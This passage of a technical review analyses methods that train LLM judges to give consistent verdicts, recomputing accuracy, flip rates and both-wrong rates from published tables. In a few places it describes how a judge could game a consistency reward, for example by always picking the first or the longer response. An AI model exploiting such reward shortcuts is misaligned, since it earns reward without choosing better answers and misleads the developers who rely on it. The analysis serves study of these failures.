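|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| Imitation with labels | 82.7 | 65.0 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 51.7 | 70.7 |
| GRPO with labels | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
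| Majority vote | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the critique reward | 84.9 | 64.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM scored a point higher than training with human labels. Majority-vote training improved on the untrained judge overall and beat training with human labels on JudgeBench, but it lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Training the judge to agree with its own votes therefore seems to have made it steadier on one benchmark and less accurate on another. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to growing bias in the pseudo-labels late in training.

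With three other starting models, the advantage over human labels was between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, and one of its tables gives ConsistRM's JudgeBench score as 55.9 instead of 56.9, so differences of about a point aren't reliable.

ConsistRM's training also made small use of labels. Liang and colleagues first removed the pairs on which all eight rollouts of the untrained judge matched the human label. This probably didn't help much, because unanimous rollouts would have taught the judge little anyway. But they kept the pairs on which all eight rollouts were wrong, and a program without labels couldn't have distinguished those from the pairs they removed.

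#### Why the memory helps

Removing the memory lowered the average to 70.4, slightly below the untrained judge's, while removing the current vote lowered it only to 72.3. The version without the current vote should keep the labels the untrained judge set, since no new votes can change them, yet it did almost as well as GRPO with human labels.

Even with both parts, the first label is hard to overturn under the published algorithm. If the untrained judge's vote favours response A, the memory starts at full strength for A. If all eight rollouts choose B on the next pass, the two averages cancel and no rollout earns a reward. The label can switch to B only on a later pass, and training makes only four passes through the data.

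Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the labels fixed while the judge changes. If the labels came from a vote that was updated along with the judge, they could reinforce the judge's drift. However, fixing the labels also makes early mistakes hard to correct.

Liang and colleagues give a different explanation. They report that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over the first 320 training steps, and they credit the combination of current and past votes. But when they removed the incorrect pseudo-labels and trained again, the average barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.3, so the incorrect labels seem to have done little damage.

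With the memory in place, the critique reward raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average on RewardBench and JudgeBench by 1.3 points. Also rewarding unusual critiques lowered the average from 68.2 to 65.8. Replacing similarity with the judge's confidence in its own words lowered it to about 65.5, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the judge becoming confidently wrong.

One example suggests that a judge's critique can have little influence on its verdict. A user asks whether "the NHI" takes a top-down or bottom-up approach. One response discusses national health insurance in general, and the other assumes that the user means Taiwan. Before and after training, the judge calls the first response accurate but general and the second specific but incomplete. Only the verdict changes: the judge prefers the second response before training and the first afterward, in agreement with the human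 label.

#### Fewer flips, but more consistent errors

Liang and colleagues also report that ConsistRM reduces position bias. For Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2% on RewardBench and from 50.0% to 56.1% on JudgeBench. With human-label training, the shares were only 71.4% and 51.1%.

The paper gives single-order accuracy on RewardBench as well. If the better response came first in about half of those pairs, single-order accuracy is a fair estimate of average accuracy, and the other shares follow from it:

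| Qwen3-4B on RewardBench | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.6% | 69.7% | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| GRPO with labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 11.4% | 17.2% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 13.6% | 12.2% |

ConsistRM reduced flips by 5.0 points more than label training did. Of these, 2.8 points became right in both orders and 2.2 became wrong in both, so average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The larger improvement in "position bias" is therefore mostly greater consistency, with very little extra ability to choose the better response. ConsistRM is also the only one of the three judges that is wrong in both orders more often than the untrained model.

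ConsistRM's reward doesn't directly oppose position bias, because every rollout for a pair presents the responses in the same order. A judge that always picks the first response would give the same verdict in every rollout and earn the full reward. The drop in flips must be a side effect, perhaps because training strengthened the judge's preferences about the responses enough to outweigh position.

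### A judge that grades itself against its own ranking

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used one model as both writer and judge, with no labels for either role. For each prompt, the model writes four responses and judges each of the six pairs four times. The program ranks the responses by how often they win. A verdict earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser, −1 if below, and 0 if they tie.

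A consistency reward can score a judge on whether its verdicts across a set of comparisons fit together logically. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, a verdict for C over A will usually lower its reward. But a judge that always chose the longer response would also be perfectly consistent, even when the longer response was worse.

The program swaps the order of the two responses in half of the judgments for each pair, so a judge that always picks the first response gives every response the same number of wins and earns nothing. If the program always listed the responses in the same order, that judge would produce a perfectly consistent ranking and earn the maximum reward. When Ou and colleagues removed the swaps, their judge developed a position bias toward the second response.

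SERL also controls for length. When it rewards the writer, it normally counts only comparisons between responses of similar length, and it gives shorter winners more credit. Without these controls, the average summary grew from around 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations.

The extended version of the paper, *SERL* (2025), reports that the judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training. Ignoring ties, the share of its verdicts matching its own ranking rose from 72.5% to 80%. These percentages measure only the judge's agreement with itself, but *SERL* describes the result as 80% "accuracy in terms of global consistency" and concludes that the judgments are reliable.

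Some indirect evidence suggests that the judge's reward is useful. When Ou and colleagues removed it, the model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answers to general questions, fell from 59.9% to 54.5%. GPT-4o also preferred the summaries and stories written by the model trained with the reward. But these results measure the model's writing, which the judge could have improved by giving steadier feedback without choosing better responses more often.

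### A judge that agrees with its own separate verdicts

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) trained judges for a different kind of consistency. The judges read a conversation and decide whether it breaks any of 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. They can check the rules all together or one at a time. A judge that finds a violation when checking one rule alone should also find a violation when checking all the rules together.

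A judge often reaches different verdicts on the same conversation depending on how many rules it considers at once. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it judged all the rules together. Across six judges, this kind of inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57, nearly always because the judge was more lenient with the full set.

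Liao and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma-4-31B to give more consistent verdicts. They first recorded the untrained model's separate verdicts on each rule. The reward for a verdict on the full set of rules was the estimated probability that it matched those separate verdicts combined. No human decided which conversations really broke a rule.

On conversations held out from training, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% on single rules, so it mostly moved in the intended direction. It still used all three verdicts (yes, no and unsure), which rules out the simplest way to cheat, giving the same answer every time. Its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, and it examined individual rules in more depth.

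A reward for agreement doesn't determine whether the new verdicts are better, or which verdicts should change to match the others. Liao and colleagues point out that training the single-rule verdicts to match the full-set verdict would be equally valid, and that developers should choose the direction explicitly.

The combined verdicts are also suspect because false alarms accumulate across rules. If the untrained judge wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time on each rule, and these errors were independent, it would report at least one violation in 68% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Training the full-set verdict to match would then teach the judge to repeat those false alarms. The judge's leniency with the full set could partly come from correctly ignoring weak signs of a violation. In the melatonin example, however, the stricter verdict looks better.

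### When agreement helps and when it entrenches mistakes

If training without labels made a judge always follow its own majority, its accuracy would become the share of pairs on which it was right more than half the time. This can be much higher or lower than its accuracy before training. Two hypothetical judges, each equally accurate in both orders, show the difference:

| Starting accuracy on 100 pairs | Average before | Average after |
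|---|---|---|
| 60% on 70 pairs, 30% on the other 30 | 51% | 70% |
| 95% on 60 pairs, 40% on the other 40 | 73% | 60% |

Training makes both judges perfectly consistent. The first starts out slightly better than chance on many pairs, and rewarding agreement makes it right on them more often. The second is already almost always right on some pairs, so it has little to gain there, and training removes its occasional right verdicts on the rest.

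Results from Whitehouse and colleagues suggest how much a real judge could gain this way. They took the majority of 32 verdicts from J1's 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. Voting helped most where the judge was already fairly good. It raised accuracy from 70.0% to 76.6% on the maths part of PPE Correctness, but only from 54.0% to 54.9% on the part that tests following exact instructions.

*RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the most common answer's chance of being right falls almost linearly as its share of the votes shrinks. But ConsistRM discards a pair only when its two averages cancel exactly, so a bare majority can still produce a label with full weight.

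Wrong votes don't always do harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares majority-vote rewards with correct labels on maths problems and finds that the two push the model in almost the same direction. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the correct labels, majority voting scored 0.997. The errors were "incoherent", meaning they didn't add up to a systematic push. Of 66 hard problems on which the majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps.

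Wrong votes are probably a bigger problem in judging than in maths. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, but a comparison has only one, so all the wrong votes on a pair support the same response. If those votes come from a shared preference, such as one for longer answers, they also favour the same kind of response across thousands of pairs.

Other results from maths show that the outcome varies. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), rewarding a model for matching its own majority raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 for matching a group of other models and 5.5 for correct labels. The paper's explanation is that other models don't share all of the model's systematic errors. But in a further test, the model's own majority did slightly better than the group, with gains of 9.0 and 8.5 points. *JURY-RL* (2026) reports that two related rewards for confidence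 led to early gains and then a collapse.

However, different models share many errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers and then varied the questions, for instance by rewording them or reordering the options. The two models shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as we would expect if their mistakes were independent.

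Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong, and keeping only consistent ones would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But consistent answers were so common that they accounted for 60% of all errors. When the variation was a new order of options, every consistent error was the same wrong answer each time. These models were answering questions, not comparing responses, so the percentages may not apply to judges. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample to find out how many consistent answers are wrong before relying on consistency in a new area.

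## When a pairwise judge becomes more consistent, does it pick the better response more often?

Usually it does, but by much less than one would expect from the rise in consistency. J1's stricter reward, J4R and PA-GRPO all made judges change their verdicts less often when the two responses were swapped. Their average accuracy mostly changed by three points or less, and in several tests it fell.

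Papers on these methods tend to report consistent accuracy (C) and either consistency or the flip rate (F), but not the share of pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders (W). That share is W = 1 − C − F, and average accuracy is A = C + F/2. In the tables below, figures marked "calculated" come from these formulas, not from the papers.

When a judge's verdict flips after the two responses swap places, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the judge stops flipping on that pair, it gains one correct verdict if it is now right in both orders and loses one if it is now wrong in both. Fewer flips therefore improve accuracy only if more of these pairs become right in both orders than wrong in both.

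### J1: more right in both orders, and more wrong in both

Whitehouse and colleagues tested three versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge. The first was trained on one random order of each pair, the second on both orders with an ordinary correctness reward, and the third on both orders with the stricter reward.

| Benchmark and training | C | F | W (calculated) | A (calculated) | A (published) |
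|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, one order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| PPE Correctness, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| PPE Correctness, stricter reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| JudgeBench, one order | 36.6% | 32.9% | 30.6% | 53.0% | 53.9% |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 42.0% | 27.7% | 30.3% | 55.9% | 57.3% |
| JudgeBench, stricter reward | 45.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

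(The published accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the two orders.)

On PPE Correctness, the stricter reward cut flips by 8.1 points compared with ordinary training on both orders. Consistent accuracy rose by 4.8 points and the both-wrong rate by 3.3 points. Published average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. The benchmark has about 12,700 pairs, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, and the fall could easily be due to chance. The changes in consistent accuracy and the both-wrong rate are much too large to be explained by chance.

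The calculated accuracy rises instead, from 57.5% to 58.3%, because the published figures don't quite agree. In every row except the two for the stricter reward, published accuracy is higher than C + F/2. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the counts can be recovered. The judge trained on both orders was right in exactly one order on 107 pairs, but the table lists only 97 flips. On the other ten, the judge may have given an unreadable verdict in one order, which would count as an error but not as a flip. The untrained Llama model, which probably makes more formatting mistakes, has a larger gap, 27 pairs. For the judge with the stricter reward, both counts are 91.

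If that explanation is right, the published accuracies are the better guide. In that case, the share of PPE Correctness pairs that the judge got right in neither order rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, so among pairs whose verdict stopped changing with the order of the responses, more became wrong than right.

The result is slightly better on JudgeBench, where the stricter reward raised the number of correct verdicts from 401 to 409 out of 700. But with 350 pairs, the standard error of each average accuracy is a little over 2 points, or about 16 verdicts, so this gain could also be chance. Adding the second order had raised the count more, from 377 to 401.

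The stricter reward also left a large accuracy gap between the two orders on JudgeBench. Before it, the judge was right 63.1% of the time in the first order and 51.4% in the second. Afterwards, it was right 52.3% of the time in the first and 64.6% in the second. The gap is about the same size but reversed, so the remaining flips still lean strongly toward one position.

A larger model helped far more than any of these changes. With ordinary training on both orders, the 70-billion-parameter J1 had an average accuracy of 72.6% on PPE Correctness and flipped on 21.9% of pairs.

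### J4R: where the flips went

Xu and colleagues compared J4R's method, EIS-GRPO, with several other ways of training CompassJudger-7B. Their percentages for JudgeBench convert into whole numbers of pairs:

| Training | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Correct verdicts out of 700 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 69 | 109 | 453 | 64.7% |
| Imitation | 150 | 70 | 130 | 430 | 61.4% |
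| Direct preference optimisation | 163 | 76 | 111 | 437 | 62.4% |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 182 | 75 | 93 | 457 | 65.3% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate problems | 181 | 91 | 78 | 440 | 62.9% |
| EIS-GRPO | 199 | 85 | 66 | 464 | 66.3% |

(All figures calculated. Both-order GRPO used 32 rollouts in each order and took twice as long to train as EIS-GRPO.)

EIS-GRPO removed 43 flips. The judge became right in both orders on 27 more pairs and wrong in both on 16 more, a net gain of 11 correct verdicts out of 700. Consistency rose by 12.3 points and consistent accuracy by 7.7, but average accuracy rose by only 1.6. The rise in consistency is far more than sampling error would explain, but the rise in average accuracy is well within sampling error.

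Ordinary GRPO on both orders made the judge more consistent but less accurate. It removed 31 flips, raising consistency from 68.9% to 77.7%. The judge gained 9 pairs that were right in both orders and 22 that were wrong in both, so it gave 13 fewer correct verdicts than before training. Its consistent accuracy still rose by 2.6 points, so a reader who saw only that figure would think the judge had improved.

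ReasoningJudgeBench has 1,483 pairs, so its average accuracies have a smaller standard error, about 1.1 points:

| Training | C | W (calculated) | F | A (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
| Imitation | 33.0% | 24.1% | 42.9% | 54.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.8% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 54.0% |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 41.3% | 34.2% | 24.5% | 53.6% |
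| GRPO, both orders as separate problems | 42.0% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 53.0% |
| EIS-GRPO | 45.0% | 35.5% | 19.5% | 54.8% |

Training on these pairs changed the judges' consistency much more than their average accuracy. All six judges have an average accuracy between 53.0% and 54.8%, but their flip rates range from 19.5% to 42.9%. The judge trained by imitation flipped more than twice as often as the one trained with EIS-GRPO, and its consistent accuracy was 12 points lower, but it picked the better response almost as often.

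Xu and colleagues don't publish average accuracies, so readers can't check the calculated ones, which unreadable verdicts could distort. The paper's appendix also gives slightly different figures for the same two judges on ReasoningJudgeBench, with a consistency of 67.2% for the untrained judge and 81.0% for J4R. With the appendix figures, the gain in average accuracy is 0.4 points instead of 1.4.

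The comparison most favourable to EIS-GRPO is with ordinary GRPO on both orders, since both judges saw the same swapped pairs. EIS-GRPO's average accuracy was 3.4 points higher on JudgeBench and 1.8 points higher on ReasoningJudgeBench. Each difference is only slightly larger than its standard error if the two judges' results are treated as independent, but both favour EIS-GRPO. Linking the two orders seems to work better than just including both.

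Accuracy also rose more when EIS-GRPO started from a weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, rose from a calculated accuracy of 51.3% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. After training, it was about as accurate as the version that started from CompassJudger, although it still flipped more often. No version of Qwen was trained with ordinary GRPO for comparison, so some of this gain may come from learning to judge.

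The number of rollouts made little difference to accuracy. With 16, 24, 32 and 64 rollouts per pair, calculated accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was 53.5%, 54.4%, 54.8% and 54.7%.

The gains didn't extend to every kind of judging either. After CompassJudger was trained on maths and reading comprehension, its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, a test of judging helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on a test of judging long answers to open-ended questions.

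### PA-GRPO: the best case for consistency training

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues compared PA-GRPO with plain GRPO on three models and four judging benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points from plain GRPO to PA-GRPO.

| Model and benchmark | Consistency | C | W (calculated) | A (calculated) | A (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | +7.4 | +6.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
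| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | +2.2 | +4.2 | −2.0 | +3.1 | +8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PreferenceBench | +2.1 | +3.5 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | +5.8 | +0.8 | +5.0 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | +3.9 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | +7.4 | +10.5 | −3.1 | +6.8 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, PreferenceBench | +12.3 | +7.5 | +4.8 | +1.4 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | +2.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
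| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | +1.0 | −1.7 | +2.7 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, PreferenceBench | +1.8 | +2.9 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, RewardBench | +0.7 | +2.7 | −2.0 | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Consistency rose in all twelve tests, by an average of 4.0 points. Published accuracy rose in ten, by an average of 2.6 points across all twelve, and calculated accuracy rose in nine, by an average of 1.4. This is the strongest evidence that training across both orders can improve a judge's choices as well as make them more consistent.

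The clearest success is Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench. With PA-GRPO, it was right in both orders on 45.3% of pairs, up from 34.8% with plain GRPO, and wrong in both on 24.7%, down from 27.8%. Fewer flips alone could not have reduced the share wrong in both orders. On RewardBench, Qwen3-32B was also right in both orders more often and wrong in both less often.

On JudgeBench, however, Qwen3-32B's consistency rose from 74.2% to 75.2%, while its published accuracy fell from 61.4% to 59.4% and its consistent accuracy also fell. Differences this small on a small benchmark could be due to chance, although Zheng, Yuan and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs.

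Llama's result on RewardBench is harder to dismiss because that benchmark has nearly 3,000 pairs. PA-GRPO reduced the share of pairs on which Llama flipped by 5.8 points, but the share it got wrong in both orders rose by almost as much. A comparison with PIF, an older supervised method for making models less sensitive to answer labels, suggests the same. The Llama judges trained with the two methods were right in both orders about equally often, on 62.0% of RewardBench pairs with PIF and 62.3% with PA-GRPO. The PA-GRPO judge flipped on fewer pairs (17.3% against 23.3%) but was wrong in both orders on more (20.4% against 14.7%). The PIF judge was therefore more accurate, at 73.7% against 71.0%, even though it was less consistent.

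#### Accuracies that don't add up

Some of PA-GRPO's published accuracies are too high for the other numbers in the same row. A flipped pair includes at most one correct verdict out of two, so average accuracy can be at most consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate. On JudgeBench, the Llama judge had a consistent accuracy of 32.4% and flipped on 41.7% of pairs, which limits its average accuracy to 53.3%, but the published figure is 57.1%. Plain GRPO has the opposite discrepancy, with a published accuracy of 48.2% where the same calculation gives 50.2%. The published gain of 8.9 points over plain GRPO is therefore doubtful, and 3.1 points is a safer estimate.

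A published accuracy below C + F/2 is easier to explain than one above it, since some inconsistent pairs may contain a wrong verdict and an unreadable one. Qwen3-32B's accuracies on MT-Bench and JudgeBench are 2.4 to 3.6 points above C + F/2. The gap is nearly the same with both training methods, so it hardly affects the comparison between them.

#### The agreement reward alone

When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues added only PA-GRPO's agreement reward to plain GRPO, Llama's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 80.6% to 83.1%, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.2%. The share of comparisons in which swapping the responses changed Llama's verdict fell by 2.5 points. Of those, 1.1 points became right in both orders and 1.4 points became wrong in both.

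The changes on the other three benchmarks were smaller. Consistency rose by 0.4 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell slightly on two and rose by 0.4 points on PreferenceBench. So the agreement reward alone made the judge slightly more consistent but no more accurate.

The agreement reward worked better when added to a judge that already had the joint advantage. It raised published accuracy on all four benchmarks and calculated accuracy on three. On the fourth, RewardBench, calculated accuracy fell by 0.8 points and the both-wrong rate rose from 17.6% to 20.4%.

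Like raising the weight of the agreement reward, λ, lowering it to 0.5 had only small effects:

| λ | MT-Bench, A | MT-Bench, consistency | JudgeBench, A | JudgeBench, consistency | RewardBench, A | RewardBench, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 56.5% | 55.4% | 70.7% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 88.0% | 57.1% | 58.3% | 71.0% | 82.7% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 88.6% | 56.8% | 55.9% | 70.3% | 82.5% |

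(Accuracies as published. Those for JudgeBench are all higher than the rest of their rows allow.)

On MT-Bench, each increase in λ made the judge more consistent and less accurate. On the other two benchmarks, the judge was most consistent and most accurate at λ = 1, but the gain in accuracy was less than a point.

### The same judge with different swaps

The results that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues got for the trained Llama judge on JudgeBench, changing only the labels or only the order, can be split in the same way:

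| What changes | C | W (calculated) | F | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 45.8% | 33.2% | 21.0% | 56.3% |
| Order only | 27.7% | 17.8% | 54.5% | 55.0% |

The published accuracy matches the formula in both rows. Both rows use the same judge and pairs, and accuracy differs by only 1.3 points, but consistent accuracy differs by 18.1 points and consistency by 33.5. Consistent accuracy can therefore depend heavily on which irrelevant detail the tester changes. When only the order changed, the judge flipped on more than half of the pairs, which is more than random guessing would produce.

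The trained judge's stability on PreferenceBench depended partly on the usual layout, in which the first response is always A. Under the standard swap, which changes each response's order and label together, the judge had an accuracy of 86.2% and a consistency of 87.2%. When only the labels or only the order changed, accuracy fell to about 75% and consistency to between 63% and 67%. Half of the prompts in those tests listed response B before response A, an arrangement the judge never saw in training. There are no such results for the judge before training, so it is unclear whether PA-GRPO reduced the effect of order, the effect of labels, or only their combined effect.

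### MJ1: high accuracy without a test of the consistency reward

MJ1 has the most impressive accuracy of these judges. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a set of 4,000 comparisons involving images, it picked the better response 77.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for its starting model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and 76.3% for the much larger Gemini 3 Pro.

Kumar and colleagues report no version of MJ1 trained without the consistency reward, so it is unknown how much of this 18.5-point gain comes from that reward. MJ1's training also included imitation of another model's written reasoning, a correctness reward during reinforcement learning, and 70,000 examples similar to the benchmark's tasks. The structured prompt makes the judge describe the images before evaluating the responses. Even without training, this prompt raised the starting model's accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7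 points on visual reasoning.

The paper doesn't give a flip rate either. With balanced labels, the judge must have flipped on at least a third of pairs to choose response A twice as often as B, as it did earlier. Afterwards it chose A and B equally often, which it could do without flipping at all, and its accuracy of 77.0% is compatible with any flip rate up to 46%. The reward clearly removed the lean toward A, but its effect on flips and accuracy has not been measured.

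### What is a stable verdict worth?

A judge that reads each pair once, in a random order, is right with probability A, however often it flips, so removing flips doesn't improve its average result unless A also rises. One defence of consistency training is that a stable verdict is useful even if it is no more accurate, because nobody can influence the result by choosing which response goes first, and a single call gives the same answer as two. This matters when a developer needs millions of judgments or when users can challenge a result.

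Stability is more valuable to a developer who judges every pair in both orders and discards the flips. The accuracy of the remaining verdicts is C/(C + W):

| Judge and benchmark | Pairs kept before | Accuracy on them | Pairs kept after | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B, PPE Correctness | 63.2% | 61.9% | 71.3% | 61.6% |
| J4R, JudgeBench | 68.9% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 70.1% |
| J4R, ReasoningJudgeBench | 68.6% | 55.0% | 80.5% | 55.9% |

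(Accuracies calculated. "Before" means ordinary training on both orders for J1 and the untrained judge for J4R.)

In each case, the more consistent judge settles more pairs at about the same accuracy. This helps if flipped pairs would otherwise be discarded. But a flip is also a sign that the judge is unreliable on that pair, and consistency training removes some of these signs without correcting the errors. If a person reviewed every flip on JudgeBench, they would review 43 fewer pairs with J4R than with the untrained judge, but miss 16 more errors.

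#### Ranking many texts

For rankings, the value of consistency depends on which pairs flip. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality, and compared the results with human ratings. They combined the verdicts using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text *i* beats text *j* at σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

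If two texts differ in strength by 0.2, the stronger one should win 55% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is hardly surprising and has little effect on the ranking. If they differ by 3, the stronger one should win 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict conflicts strongly with the model and can distort the ranking. Reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly the gap in strength.

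The results fit this argument. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs, and it chose the first text whenever its verdict changed with the order. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, about the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, overall consistency had a correlation of 0.56 with ranking quality, which was not statistically significant. Consistency on the quarter of pairs with the largest quality gaps had a statistically significant correlation of 0.90 with ranking quality.

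Each judge appears twice among those 12 points, so even the stronger correlation needs more data. Still, that correlation suggests that consistency training would improve a ranking mainly by removing flips on pairs with a clear winner. PA-GRPO trains on pairs where Llama flipped, and such pairs are often close. Brocai and Becker accept that reducing position bias can help an already good judge separate close texts, which matters more when the systems being ranked are nearly equal.

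They also point out that their argument matters less for tasks with objective answers and clearly separated candidates. JudgeBench questions, for instance, have definite answers, so every flip includes an error, even if the two responses look similar.

#### More flips became right than wrong

The uneven split of the lost flips, another possible defence, adds no evidence beyond the small rise in average accuracy. For J4R, a net 27 flips became right and 16 wrong on JudgeBench, and a net 109 became right and 68 wrong on ReasoningJudgeBench. (Some pairs may also have moved in the other direction.) The judge therefore did better than if it had settled the same number of flips by coin toss. However, the excess of right over wrong is exactly its gain in correct verdicts, 11 on JudgeBench and 41 on ReasoningJudgeBench, which the rise in average accuracy already reflects.

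Whether a ratio of 27 to 16 is good depends on how well a developer could settle the flips without training.

### Judging in both orders instead

A developer can run an unchanged judge in both orders and combine the results. If the judge returns only a letter, this doesn't improve average accuracy, because a flip gives one vote to each response. But the judge's probabilities for the two letters, averaged over both orders, often favour the better response, as Wang, Zhang and Choi found with Llama-3.1-8B.

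If averaging settled 63% of the untrained CompassJudger's flips correctly, the same proportion as J4R's 27 out of 43, the judge would be right on 68.7% of JudgeBench pairs. That is slightly better than J4R's 66.3%, but it takes two calls per pair instead of one. Averaging J4R's probabilities would also give 68.7% if it settled the remaining flips equally well.

Consistency training does, however, lower the highest accuracy that averaging can reach. If both orders favour the worse response, their average does too, so averaging can be right only on pairs outside W. For CompassJudger, EIS-GRPO lowered this limit from 80.3% to 75.7% on JudgeBench and from 69.1% to 64.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench. J1's stricter reward lowered it from 75.9% to 72.6% on PPE Correctness, calculated from the published flip rates. The limit falls because training makes the judge consistently choose the worse response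 on some pairs where it had been uncertain, and a second call can no longer correct those errors.

Recent measurements of the effect of combining both orders vary widely. *Joint Consistency* (2026) uses pairwise judgments to help choose among several solutions to maths competition problems. Accuracy was 97.1% when each pair was judged in both orders and 96.8% with a single order. The single-order result left little room to improve, and the method also uses separate scores for each solution, so one biased comparison matters less.

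*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger gain when a judge has to pick the most factual of several responses. Combining judgments from seven orderings of the responses raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% on 300 examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Some of the improvement may come from averaging out ordinary randomness over seven calls rather than from changing the order.

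Repeating a judgment in the same order does not remove position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that a preference for the first position affects every trial, so it can still skew the majority after many trials. Repetition does reduce random errors. A majority vote over 32 verdicts in one order raised J1-8B's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.2% to 61.9%. J4R's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 56.9% to 62.0% with four votes in each order and to 64.9% with 30. These gains are larger than most of the changes in average accuracy from consistency training, but repetition takes more compute every time the judge runs.

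Zheng, Yuan and colleagues compared PA-GRPO with methods that correct an untrained model's bias during use. PriDe, for example, estimates how much the model favours each label regardless of the responses and removes that preference from the model's probabilities. On MT-Bench, PriDe raised Llama's accuracy from 59.6% to 65.6%, while PA-GRPO reached 77.6%. PriDe was a weak alternative to training, since the untrained model reached 68.7% by reasoning before answering, without PriDe.

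The J1, J4R and PA-GRPO results don't compare the same judge before and after training with its probabilities averaged over both orders, which would be a more demanding test. For judges that write long reasoning, the probabilities would have to come from several sampled verdicts in each order, because the written reasoning usually makes the final verdict almost certain. If the trained judge still chose the better response more often than the untrained one with the same number of calls, consistency training would have improved its judgment and not just removed the need for a second call.

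## Does scoring one response at a time work better than comparing two?

Scoring responses one at a time removes position bias, but it doesn't reliably make a judge better at choosing between them. J1's pointwise judges get more pairs right than its pairwise judges if a pairwise judge gets credit only when it is right in both orders. Most of that lead disappears if ties and verdicts that flip with the order count as half right.

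### Learning to score without any scores

Whitehouse and colleagues had no correct scores for J1's pointwise judge to learn from, so they used the pairwise judge's training pairs. The pointwise judge scores each response in a pair separately from 0 to 10. If the better response gets the higher score, both rollouts earn a reward of 1. Otherwise, both earn 0.

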